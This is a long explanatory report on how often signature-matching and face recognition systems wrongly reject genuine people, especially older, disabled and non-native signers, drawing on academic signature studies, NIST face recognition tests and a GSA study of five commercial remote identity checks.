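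A shared acceptance threshold can cause more errors than separate thresholds because some people sign more consistently than others. Suppose a steady signer's genuine signatures score between 70 and 90 and forgeries of them between 40 and 60, while an unsteady signer's genuine signatures score between 35 and 55 and forgeries of them between 10 and 30. Separate thresholds of 65 for the steady signer and 32 for the unsteady signer would separate genuine signatures from forgeries without error. A shared threshold of 65 would stop every forgery but reject all the unsteady signer's genuine signatures. A shared threshold of 32 would accept every genuine signature but also every forgery of the steady signer's. People with a tremor probably often score like the unsteady signer.

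Extra reference signatures help under either kind of threshold, which supports the advice of Baumeister and colleagues to keep several signatures for each voter. Better programs also help. De Moura and colleagues reduced the shared-threshold error rate on CEDAR to 5.7% using a network that another research group had trained.

### Why the rates do not carry over to ballots

Several features of these tests make false rejections look rarer than they would be in an election. The volunteers knew they were supplying samples and signed repeatedly in one sitting or over a few days, so their handwriting had little time to change. A county may hold a single signature, made years earlier at a licensing office. Huang and Lu scanned at 600 dots per inch, while many of the licence signatures in Clark County were below 200 dots per inch.

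Researchers also reduce irregularities in the signatures they collect. Soleimani, Fouladi and Araabi (2016), in *UTSig*, gave signers a new form whenever a signature crossed the edge of its box. Özyurt, Majidpour and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Handwriting Signature Verification*, collected 30 signatures from each of 420 students and staff at a university in Iraq, on two sheets of paper ruled into boxes, and required each person to use the same type of signature throughout. Their program reached 97.7% accuracy, but the collection has no forgeries, so the program only had to match signatures to known signers.

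The choice of threshold, by contrast, could make false rejections less common in an election office than in the laboratory. An equal error rate gives the same weight to accepting skilled forgeries as to rejecting genuine signatures, and often half of the signatures tested are forgeries. Almost all ballot signatures are genuine, so an office could accept a larger share of forgeries than the laboratory does in return for fewer false rejections. A voter could therefore face a rate above or below 12.9%.

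The tests are also small. De Moura and colleagues note that most studies use hundreds or thousands of writers, while American states counted 46.8 million postal ballots in 2024. Their own CEDAR result comes from 28 people, too few to calculate a separate error rate for any subgroup.

Perfect scores need especially careful interpretation. *SigNet* (Dey, Dutta and colleagues, 2017) reported no errors on CEDAR, but the model was trained on 50 of the dataset's signers and tested on the other five. Huang and Lu point out that CEDAR's genuine and forged images have visibly different backgrounds. A program that keeps the background could tell them apart by the paper instead of the writing.

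### Results within each script

Signatures differ between writing traditions in ways that could affect matching software. Persian signatures are often flowing shapes unrelated to the letters of the name, and Soleimani and colleagues found that they have fewer crossings and stroke ends than Dutch, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese ones. Dey and colleagues describe Bengali and Hindi signatures as looking like ordinary text, with the full name written out.

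However, signatures in other scripts are not consistently harder to verify than Latin ones when researchers train and test a program on the same collection. Dey and colleagues' program falsely rejected 13.9% of genuine Bengali signatures and 15.4% of Hindi ones, against 23.2% in the Western collection GPDS300. In each collection, it accepted forgeries at the same rate as it rejected genuine signatures. Özyurt and colleagues cite a 2021 program that reached 99% accuracy on a public collection of Chinese signatures, but the collection covers only 20 signers.

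Soleimani and colleagues applied one method to seven collections, using only genuine samples to model each person's signature. The method was simple by today's standards and had high error rates.

| Collection | Writing | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MCYT-75 | Spanish | 25.9% |
| SigComp2011 | Dutch | 32.0% |
| FUM | Persian | 26.2% |
| UTSig | Persian | 32.5% |
| SigWiComp2013 | Japanese | 33.1% |

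The other two collections contain only two or three signers each. Error rates differ by about six points between the two Persian collections, and by about the same amount between the Spanish and Dutch ones. The collectors' methods and choice of signers seem to affect the error rate at least as much as the script does.

### Training on one script and testing on another

A vendor's program may have to process scripts that were rare or absent in its training data. Researchers simulate this by training on one collection and testing on another. In *SURDS*, Chattopadhyay and Bhattacharya (2022) trained programs on Bengali or Hindi signatures and tested them on Dutch ones.

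| Trained on | Tested on | False acceptance | False rejection | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | Bengali | 19.9% | 5.4% | 12.7% |
| Bengali | Dutch | 43.5% | 19.3% | 31.4% |
| Hindi | Hindi | 12.0% | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Hindi | Dutch | 40.1% | 6.6% | 23.4% |

Both programs did much worse on Dutch signatures, mainly because they accepted forgeries. The program trained on Hindi rejected a smaller share of genuine Dutch signatures than of genuine Hindi ones. Grother and colleagues reported a similar pattern for faces from unfamiliar groups.

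The split between rejected genuine signatures and accepted forgeries is less certain than the overall decline, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on each test set. An office would keep its existing threshold. With that threshold, the program would reject many more genuine Dutch signatures if it gave all Dutch signatures lower scores, and accept more forgeries if it gave them all higher scores.

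It is also unclear how much of the decline comes from the script. The Dutch collection differs from the Indian ones in its pens, scanners and forgers as well as its alphabet. Dey and colleagues found that a program always did best on the collection it had trained on, even among three Western collections with similar-looking signatures. *Signature Forgery Detection* (Ramos Parracho, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, took a program trained on two collections, including the English-language CEDAR, and tested it on the Western signatures of GPDS Synthetic. The program scored 0.53 on a scale where 1 means genuine pairs always rank above forged ones and 0.5 is chance. Reducing each signature to a set of outlines before training raised the score only to 0.63.

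Other programs transfer well between datasets. In *A white-box analysis on the writer-independent dichotomy transformation* (2020), a classifier trained on GPDS did about as well on MCYT as one trained on MCYT, and better on CEDAR than one trained on CEDAR. In *Quasi-Synthetic Riemannian Data Generation for Writer-Independent Offline Signature Verification* (2025), Zois, Diaz and colleagues trained on CEDAR and tested on Bengali signatures, then did the reverse. The equal error rate stayed below 0.4% both ways. Their method summarises how simple measurements of the ink vary together across parts of the signature, rather than learning from whole images. This may make it less dependent on the shapes of particular letters.

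Zois and colleagues gave the program ten reference signatures per signer and calculated the equal error rate separately for each person, which amounts to using personal thresholds. An office with one old reference and a shared threshold should expect a much higher rate. But personal thresholds alone do not explain the low rate Zois and colleagues found, since de Moura and colleagues got errors of around 4% to 5% on CEDAR with comparable advantages.

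Huang and Lu call it impractical to train a Chinese system on Western signatures, and Soleimani and colleagues say that Persian signatures need a Persian collection. Both make these claims to justify collecting new data, but the results of Zois and colleagues suggest that the claims are too strong as a general rule. How well a program handles an unfamiliar script depends on how it works and what it was trained on, so an office would have to test its own product.

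### People who sign in a second script

Cross-script tests measure how well a program handles a script it was not trained on. The Dutch signers in the test by Chattopadhyay and Bhattacharya were presumably signing as they always did. A non-native writer may instead be unpractised in the Latin alphabet, which the software handles well. Cross-script results therefore cannot be used to estimate that writer's false rejection rate.

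None of the collections described here identifies people signing in a second script. CEDAR's 55 signers came from "various cultural and professional backgrounds", so some may have learned to write in another script, but the published description does not identify them. BHSig260 has separate groups of Bengali and Hindi signers but no English signatures from the same people, so researchers cannot use it to measure whether people sign less consistently in one script than in another.

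HanSig's volunteers come closest to immigrants signing in a new alphabet in one respect, because they had to learn unfamiliar signatures. But they wrote Chinese names, practiced until they were proficient, and had no old reference signature to match. An immigrant who gave a first Latin-alphabet signature at a licensing office may have had much less practice.

A direct test would have people who first learned to write in Chinese, Arabic or Hindi sign in that script and in Latin letters on several days. It would also need a comparison group of the same age who have always signed in Latin letters, and the same threshold for everyone. If the program falsely rejected the first group's Latin signatures more often than those in their first script, that would suggest the writers lacked practice. The program's training would be the likelier cause if it falsely rejected more of the signatures in their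 first script.

Some signature systems first identify the script and then pass the image to a verifier built for it. Soleimani and colleagues cite such a design for Hindi and English. This design would not help a voter whose reference signature is in one script and whose ballot signature is in another, as can happen when an immigrant starts signing in English. The two signatures may share no letters, so even a perfect verifier has little to compare. Collecting a new reference signature would solve this problem more reliably than better software.

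### Older signers and people who are ill

Laboratory research has done little to measure errors among older people. The participants in UTSig were male students aged 18 to 31, with an average age of 24. When Soleimani and colleagues compared ten public collections, only their own, UTSig, had extra information attached to the signatures, namely the forgers' ratings of their own forgeries. None of the ten included signers' ages or disabilities as data that researchers could use to break down the results.

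The gap is unusual among biometric tools. The survey by Drozdowski and colleagues lists studies of demographic differences in face, fingerprint, finger vein, iris and palm print recognition, but none in signature recognition. Several of the listed studies found poorer fingerprint images from elderly people.

Researchers have paid a little more attention to the time between samples. Soleimani and colleagues compared signature collections, and none with a stated signing period covered more than 15 days. Galbally and colleagues studied signatures over 15 months, which is still much shorter than the decades between some voters' signatures. Their study also tested online verification, while election offices use offline verification.

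Neither this laboratory work nor the medical review by Vitale and colleagues gives a false rejection rate for people with Parkinson's disease, essential tremor, stroke or dementia. But the medical findings allow some reasonable predictions about which designs would work for these writers.

Chattopadhyay and Bhattacharya crop each image tightly around the ink and enlarge or shrink it to a standard size. This would hide most of the shrinking that Parkinson's disease causes, although the pen strokes of a small signature would look thicker. De Moura and colleagues place every signature on a canvas as large as the biggest sample before resizing, which preserves differences in size. The same shrunken signature might therefore pass one program and fail the other. A tremor would remain visible after either kind of resizing, because it alters the line itself.

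An online system that records pen speed could treat a stroke patient's slower writing as a sign of forgery, while a scan of the finished signature would show much less of the change. A bank that verifies signatures on a tablet could therefore have more trouble with people recovering from a stroke than a county that checks signatures on scanned envelopes would, even if the bank's tool were more accurate for the average customer.

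Training a signature verifier to reject signatures written with the opposite hand is a common-sense way to improve it, but could directly harm people who have lost the use of their writing hand. Soleimani and colleagues asked each signer for three opposite-hand signatures and counted them as skilled forgeries, since they lack many traits of the usual signature. They then compared training a program with and without these signatures as examples of what to reject.

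| | Without opposite-hand signatures | With opposite-hand signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate | 29.7% | 29.3% |
| False rejection at the program's own threshold | 39.3% | 41.7% |
| False acceptance of skilled forgeries at that threshold | 21.3% | 18.3% |

Training the program to treat opposite-hand signatures as fraud slightly improved its equal error rate, and the researchers recommended collecting such signatures in future. At its own threshold, however, the program also rejected more ordinary genuine signatures. It could also reject the genuine signature of a person who switched hands after a stroke. The test did not measure how often this would happen, because the opposite-hand signatures were used for training. Vendors that use this method should tell their customers, and offices should ask vendors whether they use it.

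### Matching handwriting, and how well experts do it

Ordinary handwriting gives a reader more letters to compare than a signature, which is short and stylised. The best evidence on how well people compare ordinary handwriting comes from forensic document examiners, who testify in court about who wrote a document. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (2022), Hicklin and colleagues gave 86 examiners sets of handwriting samples. The researchers knew who had written each sample. The examiners reached 7,196 conclusions on 180 sets, using a five-point scale from "written" to "not written" by the same person.

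Examiners wrongly concluded that the same person had written both samples in 3.1% of comparisons between different writers. This error rate was 8.7% for twins and 2.5% for other pairs of writers. Examiners wrongly ruled out the real writer in 1.1% of comparisons between samples by the same person. Those with less than two years of formal training gave definite answers more often than better-trained examiners, but they generally made more errors and their definite answers were less often right.

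The examiners' false rejection rate of 1.1% is far below the 40% or more among the untrained volunteers who judged signatures for Herndon and colleagues, but the two groups had different tasks and answer choices. Examiners could answer that the evidence was inconclusive or only probable, and the 1.1% counts only definite wrong answers, whereas election workers must eventually accept or reject a signature. Election reviewers who may answer "I cannot tell" will make fewer definite mistakes, provided that the office does not then treat uncertainty as a mismatch. The overall rates also combine all writers, so they do not show how accurately examiners would judge a page written by somebody with Parkinson's disease.

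Montalvão, Miranda and Canuto (2017), in *Offline signature authenticity verification through unambiguously connected skeleton segments*, compared programs with the average judgment of human volunteers on the same signature images, using five references for each of 100 signers. Their best program came close to the human result by ignoring much of the detail in the shape of each stroke. They could plot human performance only as a single point because a person's private threshold, unlike a program's, cannot be adjusted. Comparisons between software and people should therefore hold one kind of error constant.

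Chauhan, Satbhai and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Model Based Handwriting Verification*, tested whether programs could tell if the same person had written two examples of the word "and". A conventional neural network trained for the task was right 84% of the time. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o was right 70% of the time without special training, and PaliGemma, a smaller Google model, had 71% accuracy after training on the task.

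Those models are now more than two years old, and current ones are much better at interpreting images, so the ranking may no longer hold. A single short word is also a harder test than a page of writing. An office that wants to use a chatbot to compare signatures would first have to test it on signatures from its own files. A general-purpose model can also produce a fluent explanation of its verdict, which may persuade a reviewer but doesn't make the verdict more likely to be right.

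## The US government's face recognition tests and older people

The UCLA Voting Rights Project wants NIST to test signature-matching software. NIST has tested face recognition software since 1999, and its results are the largest body of public evidence on the software's accuracy for older people. They contain some detail on how often the software mistakes one older person for another, but much less on how often it fails to recognise an older person.

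### How NIST runs the tests

Developers, mostly companies, send their software to NIST, which runs it on photographs the developers never see, so they can't easily tune a product to the test. The photographs come from government files and include mugshots, visa photographs and pictures from border kiosks, according to the survey *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), which counts more than 400 algorithms tested. NIST publishes the error rates under the name of each developer and algorithm. Participation is voluntary and some companies stay out, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026).

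NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, long called the Face Recognition Vendor Test, covers two tasks. In one-to-one verification, the software compares two photographs, as in most remote identity verification. In one-to-many identification, it searches a whole database for a face.

For the one-to-one tests, NIST sets a threshold for each algorithm that wrongly accepts a chosen share of pairs of different people, such as 3 in 100,000, and applies it to everyone. Many academic studies instead hold the false acceptance rate equal across groups, which amounts to giving each group its own threshold. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, criticise this practice because nearly all real systems use one fixed threshold, so such studies misstate the false rejection rates people would face in real use.

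### What the 2019 report found about age

The 2019 report is NIST's broadest study of differences between groups. Grother and his co-authors ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Each came with the person's age and sex.

To measure false acceptances, the researchers compared about 442,000 application photographs with a similar number of photographs of other people. They ran 126 algorithms on the resulting 195 billion pairs. False acceptances were more common among elderly people and children than among middle-aged adults, and most common among the very oldest and youngest. The pattern held across countries, photograph sets and algorithms, but its size varied too much to summarize in a single figure.

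False acceptance rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100 between demographic groups of all kinds, while false rejection rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. The results for older people depended on the photographs.

| Photographs compared | False rejections of older people |
|---|---|
| Two mugshots | Often lower than for younger people, with many exceptions |
| Two high-quality application photographs | Very low for everyone, so differences between groups were hard to measure |
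| An application photograph and a border-crossing photograph | Higher among people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older ones |

The lower rate of false rejections for older people in the mugshot tests may have the same cause as their extra false acceptances. If an algorithm gives pairs of older faces higher scores in general, two different older people will pass more often, but so will two photographs of the same older person. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives an invented example in which one group has more false acceptances and fewer false rejections than another at the same threshold. The 2019 report did not investigate causes, so this is only a plausible explanation for the age results.

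The border result probably has more to do with photography. Officers take border pictures quickly and in poor conditions, and underexposure hides detail in dark-skinned faces. The report does not explain why the effect was stronger in older travellers.

### The current tables

NIST last updated its summary tables for one-to-one algorithms on 5 March 2025, according to its *FRTE Demographics*. The false acceptance table covers 50 groups (five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes) and gives each algorithm's rate for people over 65 as a multiple of its rate for people aged 20 to 35. The false rejection table compares portraits with photographs taken at airport immigration and gives results only by region of birth. It doesn't show how often each algorithm rejects people over 65, although NIST has their ages.

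The one-to-many tables, which NIST updated in December 2025, also omit age for both kinds of error. NIST acknowledges there that age "has an effect too" but reports error rates only by sex and region of birth.

The Federation of American Scientists used the March 2025 table to calculate average differences in false acceptance rates for the ten best-performing algorithms.

| Groups compared | Ratio of false acceptance rates |
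|---|---|
| Over 65 against 20 to 35 | 2.9 |
| Women against men | 4.6 |
| Born in West Africa against born in Eastern Europe | 23 |

The product of these ratios is about 307, which suggests that an older woman born in West Africa faces all three effects at once. The figures for individual algorithms are consistent with this. The top performer in March 2025 falsely accepted about 1 in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, compared with about 1 in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The federation puts the ratio at 358. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from a talk in June, lists an algorithm that Innovatrics submitted in March 2023 with a rate of about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65 and 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35.

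The exact ratios warrant caution. The 2019 report gave no averages across algorithms, likening them to an average of the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. A customer uses one algorithm, whose age ratio may be well above or below 2.9. Estimates for narrow groups also rest on less data, and if an official files one person's photograph under two names, a correct match counts as a false acceptance. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the federation that racial groups differ by a factor of only about 1.5 in practice, but no published data support his estimate.

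The age gap also varies between developers, and some have reduced it. The federation followed eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions. Toshiba, Idemia and ROC had reduced all three ratios, including the one for age, while SenseTime's had grown.

A false acceptance makes an older person easier to impersonate, rather than locking them out. The risk is greatest from someone who resembles them, and a thief with a stolen identity card would probably recruit such a person. Within each country, Grother and colleagues found that false acceptances were more than ten times as common between people of the same age, sex and country as between people paired at random. A tester who sets the threshold using matched pairs will therefore choose a higher one, which will cause more false rejections.

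### Whether good photographs solve the problem

Leading algorithms now probably rarely reject older people falsely when both photographs are good. In January 2025, the best one-to-one algorithm falsely rejected 0.13% of genuine pairs at a threshold that let through 3 in 100,000 impostors. Even if the rate for people over 65 were three times as high, the upper end of the usual differences in 2019, it would be about 0.4%. NIST's summary table does not allow a direct check of this estimate.

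Worse photographs sharply raise the rate of missed matches. As of 30 March 2026, the best algorithm for comparing mugshots missed about 1 genuine pair in 500 at a stricter threshold of one false acceptance per million. When NIST compared visa photographs with pictures from a kiosk, the same algorithm missed about 1 in 30. The federation calls an increase of this size fairly typical. Neither test used selfies, but a selfie taken at home by somebody unused to a phone camera may well be closer in quality to the kiosk picture than to the mugshot.

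The camera's position can also cause errors. NIST notes that a camera not adjusted for very tall or very short people photographs the face at an angle. The same presumably happens with people who have a curved spine. Grother gives the limits for a standard portrait as five degrees of turning or nodding and eight degrees of tilting. Current software can often handle much larger angles, but somebody who cannot hold their head upright is still at a disadvantage.

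In 2019, false rejection rates ranged from below 0.5% to above 10%, depending on the algorithm. On good photographs, a customer still using the best algorithm from 2020 would see about three times as many false rejections as one using the best from 2025.

Products on sale also differ widely in rank. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reported that Entrust's latest Onfido algorithm ranked 178th in January 2026 at matching border photographs to visa photographs, up from 289th for the version before it. Customers of a bank that has not updated its Onfido software may still be checked by the older version. Ranks do not show how many more errors the 178th algorithm makes than the first, and the differences near the top may be small.

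Grother calls the continued use of old algorithms a risk and recommends contracts that require regular updates. In his 2026 slides, a 2014 algorithm from Cogent gave NIST's pair of John Lennon photographs a score that 48% of pairs of different people would also reach, so the score is useless as evidence of identity. Fewer than 1 in 2 million pairs of different people would reach the score that Idemia's 2024 algorithm gave the same photographs.

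### The age of the photograph

Face recognition software has more difficulty matching an 80-year-old to an identity photograph from 2006 than to one taken two years ago, because the face has had longer to change. It has the same difficulty with a 45-year-old whose photograph is 20 years old. Confusing a person's age with the age of the photograph can make software look biased against old people when the fault is an outdated photograph, or hide a real difficulty with old faces if a test uses only recent photographs.

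In 2019, NIST found that Asian and American Indian people had higher false rejection rates in mugshots than Black and White people. It warned that the cause might be a longer time between photographs, because ageing strongly affects false rejections.

*Does face recognition accuracy vary with age?*, a help page from the vendor SAFR, reproduces a NIST chart of false rejections by age in visa photographs. NIST assigned each pair of photographs to the average of the person's two ages, so someone photographed at 66 and 86 would be counted at 76, the same as someone photographed at 75 and 77. According to NIST's caption, the chart shows "only the effect of age, not ageing". The last age group contains only 124 comparisons. Even if the software had rejected none of them, the true rejection rate could be as high as about 2.4% by ISO's rule of thumb.

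Separate NIST tests measure the effect of ageing. In July 2019, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) introduced a set of mugshots taken over 17 years to track the effect for longer. NIST added a table on ageing to the one-to-many results in 2020, according to the change log in NIST (2021), and the one-to-one rankings have a category for mugshots taken 12 years apart. These tests measure how well algorithms handle old photographs, but not how the effect of ageing from 30 to 42 differs from that of ageing from 70 to 82.

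To separate the two effects, a tester could compare error rates for 80-year-olds with new and old reference photographs, then do the same for 50-year-olds. If old photographs raised error rates equally at both ages, an office could fix most of the problem by collecting new ones. If the 80-year-olds did worse even with new photographs, the cause would be the software or the way the photographs were taken. NIST has the ages and dates needed for this comparison.

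Leading software can match some people's photographs taken many years apart. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a database with 12 million other people and searched it using later photographs. A picture from 2021 still returned the 2004 portrait as the top result. This is a single case, and Grother still lists long-term ageing among the remaining causes of error, along with very poor image quality, childhood and injury.

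According to the 2019 report, trying again can often fix a false rejection, but it does little for somebody whose reference photograph is 15 years old, because the software will compare the next selfie with the same picture.

### What the tests leave out

The photographs are labelled with age, sex, and race or country of birth, but not disability. The closest the material comes to disability is Grother's mention of injury, which gives no error rate. NIST's results therefore cannot show whether an algorithm rejects people with facial paralysis, or people whose faces have changed after surgery or a stroke, more often than other people.

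Like other technology evaluations, NIST's matching tests leave out failures at the camera, and the 2019 report states that it did not measure difficulty of use or failure to enrol. The matching tests also leave out liveness checks. NIST evaluates software for detecting fakes in a separate track, and another US government study tested the whole process in five commercial identity checks. Somebody who can't complete a liveness check never reaches the matching stage that NIST tests, so accurate matching doesn't help them.

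The software that NIST tests may differ from the software in use. Grother and colleagues describe the submissions as prototypes that were not necessarily available as finished products. Companies keep submitting new versions, and under the rules in force in 2021 they could enter one algorithm in the one-to-many test every four months. A customer may have bought an earlier version or set a different threshold from NIST's. An outsider who knows only the vendor's name can look up a range of results, but would need the version and the threshold to find the relevant one. Even then, they would have no false rejection rate for people over 65.

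NIST tells system owners to "know their algorithm" and suggests measuring its accuracy on their own photographs, perhaps with the help of a testing laboratory. Grother's slides also state that the benchmarks are not a certification. A good result is evidence about an algorithm, but it does not mean the government has approved the product that contains it.

The tests also give developers a stronger incentive to reduce some errors than others. The 2019 report says that companies taking part mainly want to lower their overall false rejection rate. Older people are a minority in most sets of photographs, so a developer can lower that rate without doing much for them. NIST said then that it planned to push developers towards equal false acceptance rates across groups, and its current tables do this by showing the ratios between groups. Adding a column for false rejections by age would create the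 same pressure to reduce the errors that lock older people out.

### How vendors quote the results

Vendors usually quote their rank. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it was "#1" in most of the scenarios in NIST's latest one-to-many test, including a search among 12 million people. This is an achievement, but a pension office compares one selfie with one document instead of searching a database. A rank also doesn't show how many genuine users the software rejects. If the leader rejects 0.13% of them and a rival 0.14%, the difference affects 1 user in 10,000.

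Vendors can also choose the comparison that suits them. ROC (2025) advertised itself as the top American vendor, which leaves out foreign competitors. Its announcement says NIST's tests take place "under realistic operating conditions". That is partly fair, since the photographs come from working government systems, but the tests don't cover people taking selfies at home.

A claim of fairness may refer to only one kind of error. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reported Idemia's 2022 announcement that its algorithm had the most even false match rates among the 100 most accurate. The federation later found that Idemia's ratios had fallen, which supports the company's account of its progress. But similar false match rates show only that older customers are about as well protected from impersonation as younger ones, not whether the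 software wrongly rejects them more often.

Some vendors misread the results. SAFR's help page shows NIST's chart of false non-match rates, which are high for the youngest children, alongside the claim that "false matches occur more often with younger subjects". The chart shows the opposite error, the rejection of genuine users. A customer who believed the page might raise the threshold to keep impostors out, and so reject even more genuine users.

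## The US government's test of five commercial identity checks

Besides the face comparison that NIST tests, an online identity check requires the user to photograph an identity card, take a usable selfie, and pass a document check and a liveness check. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Login.gov, the sign-in service for many federal websites, tested all these steps together by buying commercial products and asking volunteers to use them on their own phones. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, which cover false rejections only.

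### Buying products in order to test them

GSA published a request for information, bought 11 products from vendors that replied, and picked five that were ready in time and worked with its study platform. NIST, by contrast, tests software that companies submit. A purchased product includes the vendor's own capture screens, document check and liveness check, so it is much closer than submitted software to what a bank's or benefit office's users encounter.

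Although GSA bought the products, a vendor that knew GSA was the customer could have relaxed its checks during the study and rejected fewer genuine users. To guard against this, the researchers randomly inserted fraudulent attempts. They did not publish how many of these each product accepted, so readers cannot tell whether the product with the fewest false rejections had better technology or a more lenient threshold.

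GSA recruited adults with a driving licence or state identity card between August 2023 and April 2024, through community outreach, social media and survey panels. Each volunteer tried all five products in random order, photographing the card and taking a selfie for each. GSA removed most of the vendors' branding and did not tell volunteers whether they had passed. The researchers reviewed every attempt by hand to keep fraud out of the results. In total, 3,991 people finished.

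The vendors appear under code names. The margin in the table is explained below.

| Code name | False rejection rate | Margin (points) | Bounds | Groups outside the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 4.5 | 6.0% to 15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 7.9 | 6.4% to 22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 4.9 | 9.7% to 19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander (lower) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 5.5 | 10.3% to 21.3% | Black; darkest skin tones (both higher) |
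| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 8.2 | 44.9% to 61.3% | None |

Even the best product turned away about one genuine user in ten. Fatima and colleagues argue that the alternatives also have drawbacks: visiting an office is less convenient, and checking only a name, birth date and Social Security number makes fraud easier. The rates may also overstate how many people such a product would end up locking out. A real applicant who fails can move to a brighter room and try again, but these volunteers did not know they had failed.

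### How the error bounds work

Some differences between groups arise by luck. The researchers compared 13 overlapping groups: five racial or ethnic groups, two sexes, three age bands and three bands of skin tone. If they had run a separate 95% test on each, and the tests were independent, a product that treated everybody alike would still have had nearly an even chance of failing at least one. They therefore used bootstrapping, a method that resamples the data to see how much results vary by chance. For Marmot it worked as follows:

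1. Calculate the false rejection rate for everyone (10.5%) and for each of the 13 groups.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size at random from the volunteers, returning each person to the pool after every draw. Some people turn up twice or more and others not at all. Everyone keeps their own groups and results.
3. Recalculate each group's rate and note how far it has moved from that group's original rate.
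4. Keep only the largest of the 13 movements.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 1,000 of these largest movements.
6. Find the value that only 2.5% of them exceed, which for Marmot was 4.5 percentage points.
7. Subtract that margin from the overall rate and add it, which gives bounds of 6.0% and 15.0%.

Fatima and colleagues call a product inequitable if any group's rate falls outside its bounds. Because step 3 ignores the direction of the movement, a cut-off exceeded 5% of the time would have been enough for a 95% bound. The stricter cut-off made the bounds slightly wider than necessary.

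The width of the bounds matters because a product is rated "equitable" whenever the data don't show a difference between groups. Marmot could have rejected 6.1% of one group and 14.9% of another and still passed. Hedgehog also had no group outside its bounds, though it rejected more than half of its genuine users.

A smaller sample can help a vendor, as the results for Badger and Wombat show. Their overall rejection rates were almost the same, but Badger's margin was 7.9 points and Wombat's was 4.9. Chance variation shrinks as the square root of a group's size grows, so Badger's smallest groups probably had about 40% as many people as Wombat's. The researchers had removed some volunteers from some vendors' results. A group with a 21% rejection rate would have been outside Wombat's bounds but inside Badger's.

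Testing each product separately can also miss a pattern across products. Only Dingo's rate for the darkest skin tones, a group of 576 people, exceeded its upper bound, but the rates for Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog all came close to theirs. High rates in four of the five products are stronger evidence of a problem than a high rate in one. The same people tried all five, though, so a few volunteers with poor cameras could have raised several rates at once.

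The measure proposed by de Freitas Pereira and Marcel uses the largest gap between any two groups, so a vendor gains nothing from a small sample. However, it treats gaps produced by chance as real. To support a claim of equal treatment, it would be better to set the largest acceptable gap in advance, say three points, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. With margins of error of 4.5 points or more, GSA's sample probably could not have ruled that out for its smallest groups.

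### Older people, disabled people and those who gave up

No age group fell outside the bounds for any product. The age bands were 18 to 30, 31 to 50, and 51 and above, so the oldest band grouped people in their early fifties with people in their eighties. If people over 80 made up 5% of that band and Marmot rejected 10.5% of the rest, it could have rejected everyone over 80 and the band's rate would still have been just under 15%, inside the bounds.

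Narrower age bands alone would not have solved this. The method uses a single margin for all groups, which depends largely on the size of the smallest group. By a rough calculation, adding a group of 100 people over 80 would have raised Marmot's margin from 4.5 to about 7 points, making it easier for every group to pass. To avoid this, GSA would have had to recruit several hundred people of that age. It recruited mainly to balance the racial groups, and people who answer survey panels or see a notice on social media are probably more comfortable with phones than most people over 80.

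The test could not compare error rates by disability because, according to GSA, volunteers answered questions about race, ethnicity, gender, age, income and education, but not disability. Some volunteers must have had disabilities. But if 1% were blind and Marmot rejected all of them, they would account for only one percentage point of its 10.5% rejection rate, and nobody could tell from the data.

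The third gap is that Fatima and colleagues counted only people who completed the whole sequence, leaving out those who stopped midway for technical or personal reasons. They acknowledge that this may make the error rates too low, since people who drop out may be less comfortable with the technology.

The effect could be large for a small group. If 100 people with a severe tremor began the test, 40 gave up because they could not hold the phone steady, and a product rejected 9 of the other 60, the published false rejection rate would be 15%, although 49 of the 100 never proved who they were. The rule also hides differences between products. A volunteer who completed four of them easily and gave up on the fifth is left out of the results for all five, including the one that caused the trouble.

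### How a good algorithm ends up in a check that often fails

Three of the five products used face algorithms that NIST had tested, and the other two vendors supplied their own report cards. Fatima and colleagues do not identify the three, but all five products rejected at least 10.5% of genuine users. The leading algorithm in NIST's tests falsely rejected 0.13% of pairs of good photographs.

A genuine user must pass every step, so the pass rates multiply. Suppose 97% of genuine users take usable pictures, 93% of those pass the document check, 95% of those pass the liveness check, and the algorithm recognises 99.5% of the people who remain. The product would then accept about 85.3% of genuine users and reject 14.7%, similar to Badger and Wombat. A perfect face algorithm would reduce the rejection rate only to 14.3%.

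The published GSA results do not show which step rejected whom. The Department of Homeland Security measured the components separately, first in tests at a facility in Maryland in 2023 and 2024 and then in a second round in 2025. For the first round, the table uses Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. For 2025, it uses the same outlet's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* and *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. An active liveness check asks the user to do something, such as blink or turn the head, while a passive one analyses a picture or short video.

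| Component | 2023–24 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching selfie to document | 16 systems; nine falsely rejected under 1% | 16 systems; ten met all minimum standards, three falsely rejected over 50% |
| Active liveness check | 6 systems; none met the 3% limit on false rejections | 6 systems; two met a 5% limit |
| Passive liveness check | 15 systems; nine met the 3% limit | 12 systems; eight met the 5% limit |
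| Document check | 12 systems; detailed results unpublished | 7 systems; one met the goal for false rejections |

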